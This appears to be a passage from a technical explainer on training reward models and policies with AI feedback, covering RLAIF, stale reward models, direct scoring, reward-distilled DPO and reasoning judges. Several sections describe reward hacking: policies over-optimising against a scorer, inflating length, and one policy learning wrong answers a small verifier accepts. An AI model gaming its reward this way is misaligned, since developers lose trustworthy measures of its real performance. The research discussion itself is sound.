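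The reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels. They agreed with people on 74.2% of summary pairs, against 79.3%, and on 67.8% of helpfulness pairs, against 76.0%. Yet raters liked the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model equally well. Similarly, RLCD's harmlessness reward models had agreed with people barely more often than chance and still improved the policy. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the human training labels, which gives the reward models trained on those labels an advantage on the test that may not carry over to the policy's own answers.

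Combining the two kinds of label did not help either. On summaries, a policy trained on both beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained only on human labels, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues used only soft AI labels in this study because a probability conveys more than a binary label, but they did not train a reward model or a policy on binary versions of the same labels. The results therefore show that a teacher's labels could replace human ones on these tasks, but not whether using soft labels helped.

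### When the reward model goes stale

A reward model usually learns from answers written before the policy starts training. As the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model stale. In the Python example, the training pairs might contain almost no long, confident wrong answers, so the student never learns to reject them, and its scores are unreliable once the policy starts writing them.

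RM-Distiller's student has this problem from the first step, because in the unlabelled scenario it learned from the answers of four other models. It also trained on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, while the policy could write answers of up to 4,096. Most answers in the AlpacaEval test were probably well under 1,024 tokens, but if the policy had found that very long answers earned higher rewards, it would have written answers longer than any text the student had seen.

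One remedy is to pause training, collect new answers from the current policy, label them and retrain the reward model. Lee and colleagues describe this as time-consuming, but labeling and retraining take little time when a teacher model replaces human annotators. The teacher could also correct the current policy's mistakes to produce contrastive pairs that target its newest faults, though Zhou and colleagues do not try this.

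### Using the teacher's score as the reward

Lee and colleagues also tested direct RLAIF, which replaces the reward model with a language model that scores each answer during training. The reward is the scoring model's expected score on the ten-point scale, rescaled to between −1 and 1. A reward model can become less accurate as the policy's answers move away from those it was trained on. Direct RLAIF avoids this problem because the scoring model isn't trained on the policy's earlier answers.

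The smallest PaLM 2 model provided the feedback for both direct and distilled rewards. On summaries, raters preferred the policy trained with direct rewards to the one trained with a distilled reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The direct policy beat the starting policy 74% of the time, and the distilled policy beat it 68% of the time. On helpfulness, the direct policy beat the starting policy 66% of the time, even though the model giving the scores was an exact copy of the starting policy.

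Lee and colleagues suggest that the result on summaries may arise because distillation loses some of the feedback model's judgement, or because the reward model becomes less accurate as the language model's outputs drift from the data the reward model was trained on. Their other figures are evidence against the first explanation. The small PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels on 62.7% of pairs, but the reward model trained on its labels agreed on 66.4%, even though its test included pairs on which people were less confident. Distillation seems to have improved the judgements on the original kind of data.

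That makes staleness more plausible, but the two methods also use the feedback model differently. It compared two summaries to produce labels for distillation and scored one summary at a time for direct rewards. It may be better at scoring than at comparing. This small model also had a strong position bias, which cannot affect it when it reads only one summary.

The computation and money needed for scoring depend on the model used. A scorer that reads an answer and outputs one number needs about as much computation as a reward model of the same size, plus a little to process its instructions. A 14-billion-parameter teacher such as Qwen3-14B needs nearly five times as much computation per answer as a three-billion-parameter student, and the developer pays for every call to a closed teacher. In ordinary RLAIF, the teacher labels the data only once, so even a very large teacher is practical.

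The practical choice is therefore often between a small live scorer and a small reward model distilled from a large teacher. Lee and colleagues did not have people compare the two directly. On summaries, the policy trained with the small live scorer beat the starting policy 74% of the time, and the policy trained with the distilled reward model beat it 71% of the time, so the large teacher offered no obvious advantage. But summarising short posts is fairly easy, and a small model may be a much worse judge of code or mathematics.

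A policy can still over-optimise when trained on direct rewards. A live scorer also makes errors that the policy can exploit, and because the scorer is not updated during training, the same error keeps yielding high rewards until someone changes the scorer or its prompt.

### Fitting the policy to reward gaps

Another way to avoid reinforcement learning is DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) examines a weakness that DPO inherits from binary labels. DPO's reward for an answer is the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training, and DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the gap between the two answers' rewards. Widening the gap always lowers this loss, so the policy can keep lowering the probability of the rejected answer without limit, and it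 need not make the preferred answer more likely. Fisch and colleagues prove that, when each answer appears in only one pair, some policies that minimise the loss give almost no probability to any answer in the training set.

They also show that pairs of very similar answers can make this worse. In a simplified model that only counts words, DPO shifts probability away from the preferred answer and toward text that repeats whatever distinguishes that answer from the rejected one. For the refined Python pair, that text would be "-1" repeated. The effect should be weaker in a real language model, which takes word order into account, but developers should be careful about using contrastive pairs made for a reward model to train a policy with DPO.

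Their alternative is to train an explicit reward model first and then fit the policy to its reward gaps. For two answers to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\left(\Delta - b\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $b$ again sets how strongly the policy stays near its start. This is the squared-error loss for training a student on score gaps, with the policy in the student's place. If $b$ is 10, a reward gap of 7 is a target for doubling the first answer's probability relative to the second's. A gap of 1 is a target for raising it by only 11%. The near tie therefore has a modest, finite effect on the policy, as it should.

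Fisch and colleagues prove that if the reward is the true one and the data cover every possible answer, the policy that minimises this loss is also the best one under the usual reinforcement learning objective. No real dataset covers every answer, so the proof does not guarantee that training will reach that policy. The practical advantage is that the developer can score all the training answers once, in advance, and the policy does not have to generate text during training.

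To guard against errors in the reward model, they also propose a pessimistic method that uses several reward models and seeks the policy with the largest improvement over the starting policy, as measured by whichever model scores that improvement lowest. Suppose one reward model scores longer answers 4 points above the starting policy's and another scores them 1 point below, while both score more accurate answers 1 point above. Averaging the scores favours the longer answers, 1.5 to 1, but taking the lower score favours the accurate ones, 1 to −1. In practice, they fit each batch to the reward model that the policy already matches best, and add a KL term that keeps the policy likely to produce the starting policy's text.

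To test this, they trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its judgments as correct. They used it to relabel the data, then selected training sets that varied in how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of pairs. When the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs, every version with distillation beat DPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, the version with a single reward model did best. DPO with the KL term but without distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

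Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the source of bias, and trained each of the five reward models on data with a different preference for length. They saw no gain when they instead built the ensemble from different checkpoints of one training run. Developers rarely know the source of bias, and may get little from an ensemble if they don't know which bias to vary.

Without an artificial bias, the benefit nearly vanished. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a Gemini judge preferred the ensemble policy to the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble policy won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, and the policy fitted to a single reward model won and lost equally often.

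These reward models learned from preference labels, not a teacher's grades. But the loss requires only a number for the score gap between the two responses in each pair, so a developer could instead use gaps from a student trained on the teacher's grades, or from the teacher's scores directly. Using the teacher's scores would avoid training a reward model, as long as the teacher had scored every pair in the training set.

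### Language models that reason before they reward

Direct RLAIF used a general-purpose model that gave a score without explaining it. More recently, researchers have trained language models specifically to judge answers during policy training, such as the calibrated judge that supplied rewards for mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage method called RLLM. The first stage uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason about answers and judge them, on synthetic tasks where a program can check its verdicts. In the second stage, this judge compares several of the policy's answers to each prompt, and its verdicts become the policy's rewards.

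The answers for the first stage come from the policy that the judge will later train. This partly addresses the staleness problem by adapting the judge to the policy's initial style and typical mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues report that such a judge works better than one trained on other models' answers, and better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, used with only a prompt. They also report that it produces better policies than ordinary reward models or rule-based checkers do, on mathematics and physics as well as on instructions with no checkable answer. They argue that ordinary reward models are easier to exploit because they do not reason before scoring. They mean reward models trained on human preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the comparison provides little evidence about a student trained on a teacher's grades.

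A judge that reasons takes a lot of compute. If it writes 500 tokens for each of 2,048 answers, it generates about a million tokens per batch. Comparing eight answers at once would reduce this to 128,000, but a reward model generates none.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a live reward can fail badly. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers are mathematical objects, such as matrices or sets of equations. A verifier checked whether each answer was equivalent to the known solution. The table gives the policy's average score on mathematics and science tests, which was 13.3 before training.

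| Verifier | Agreement with people on disputed cases | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 6.0% | 16.3 |
| Small model trained to verify | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 31.8 |

Training with the small verifier lowered the policy's score on one mathematics competition from 12.5 to 0.4, probably because the policy found wrong answers that the verifier would accept. On a dataset with mostly short numerical answers, the same three verifiers led to scores between 28.7 and 30.5, so the harm depended on how hard the answers were to check.

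Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. The agreement rates do not quite support this. They come from 168 cases selected for disagreement between the rule-based program and another language model, so the program was bound to do badly on them, but it still improved the policy a little. A verifier's average accuracy on fixed examples matters less than whether it has a mistake that the policy can learn to trigger repeatedly. The most direct way to look for such a mistake is to run a short training trial and read the answers that earn the highest rewards.
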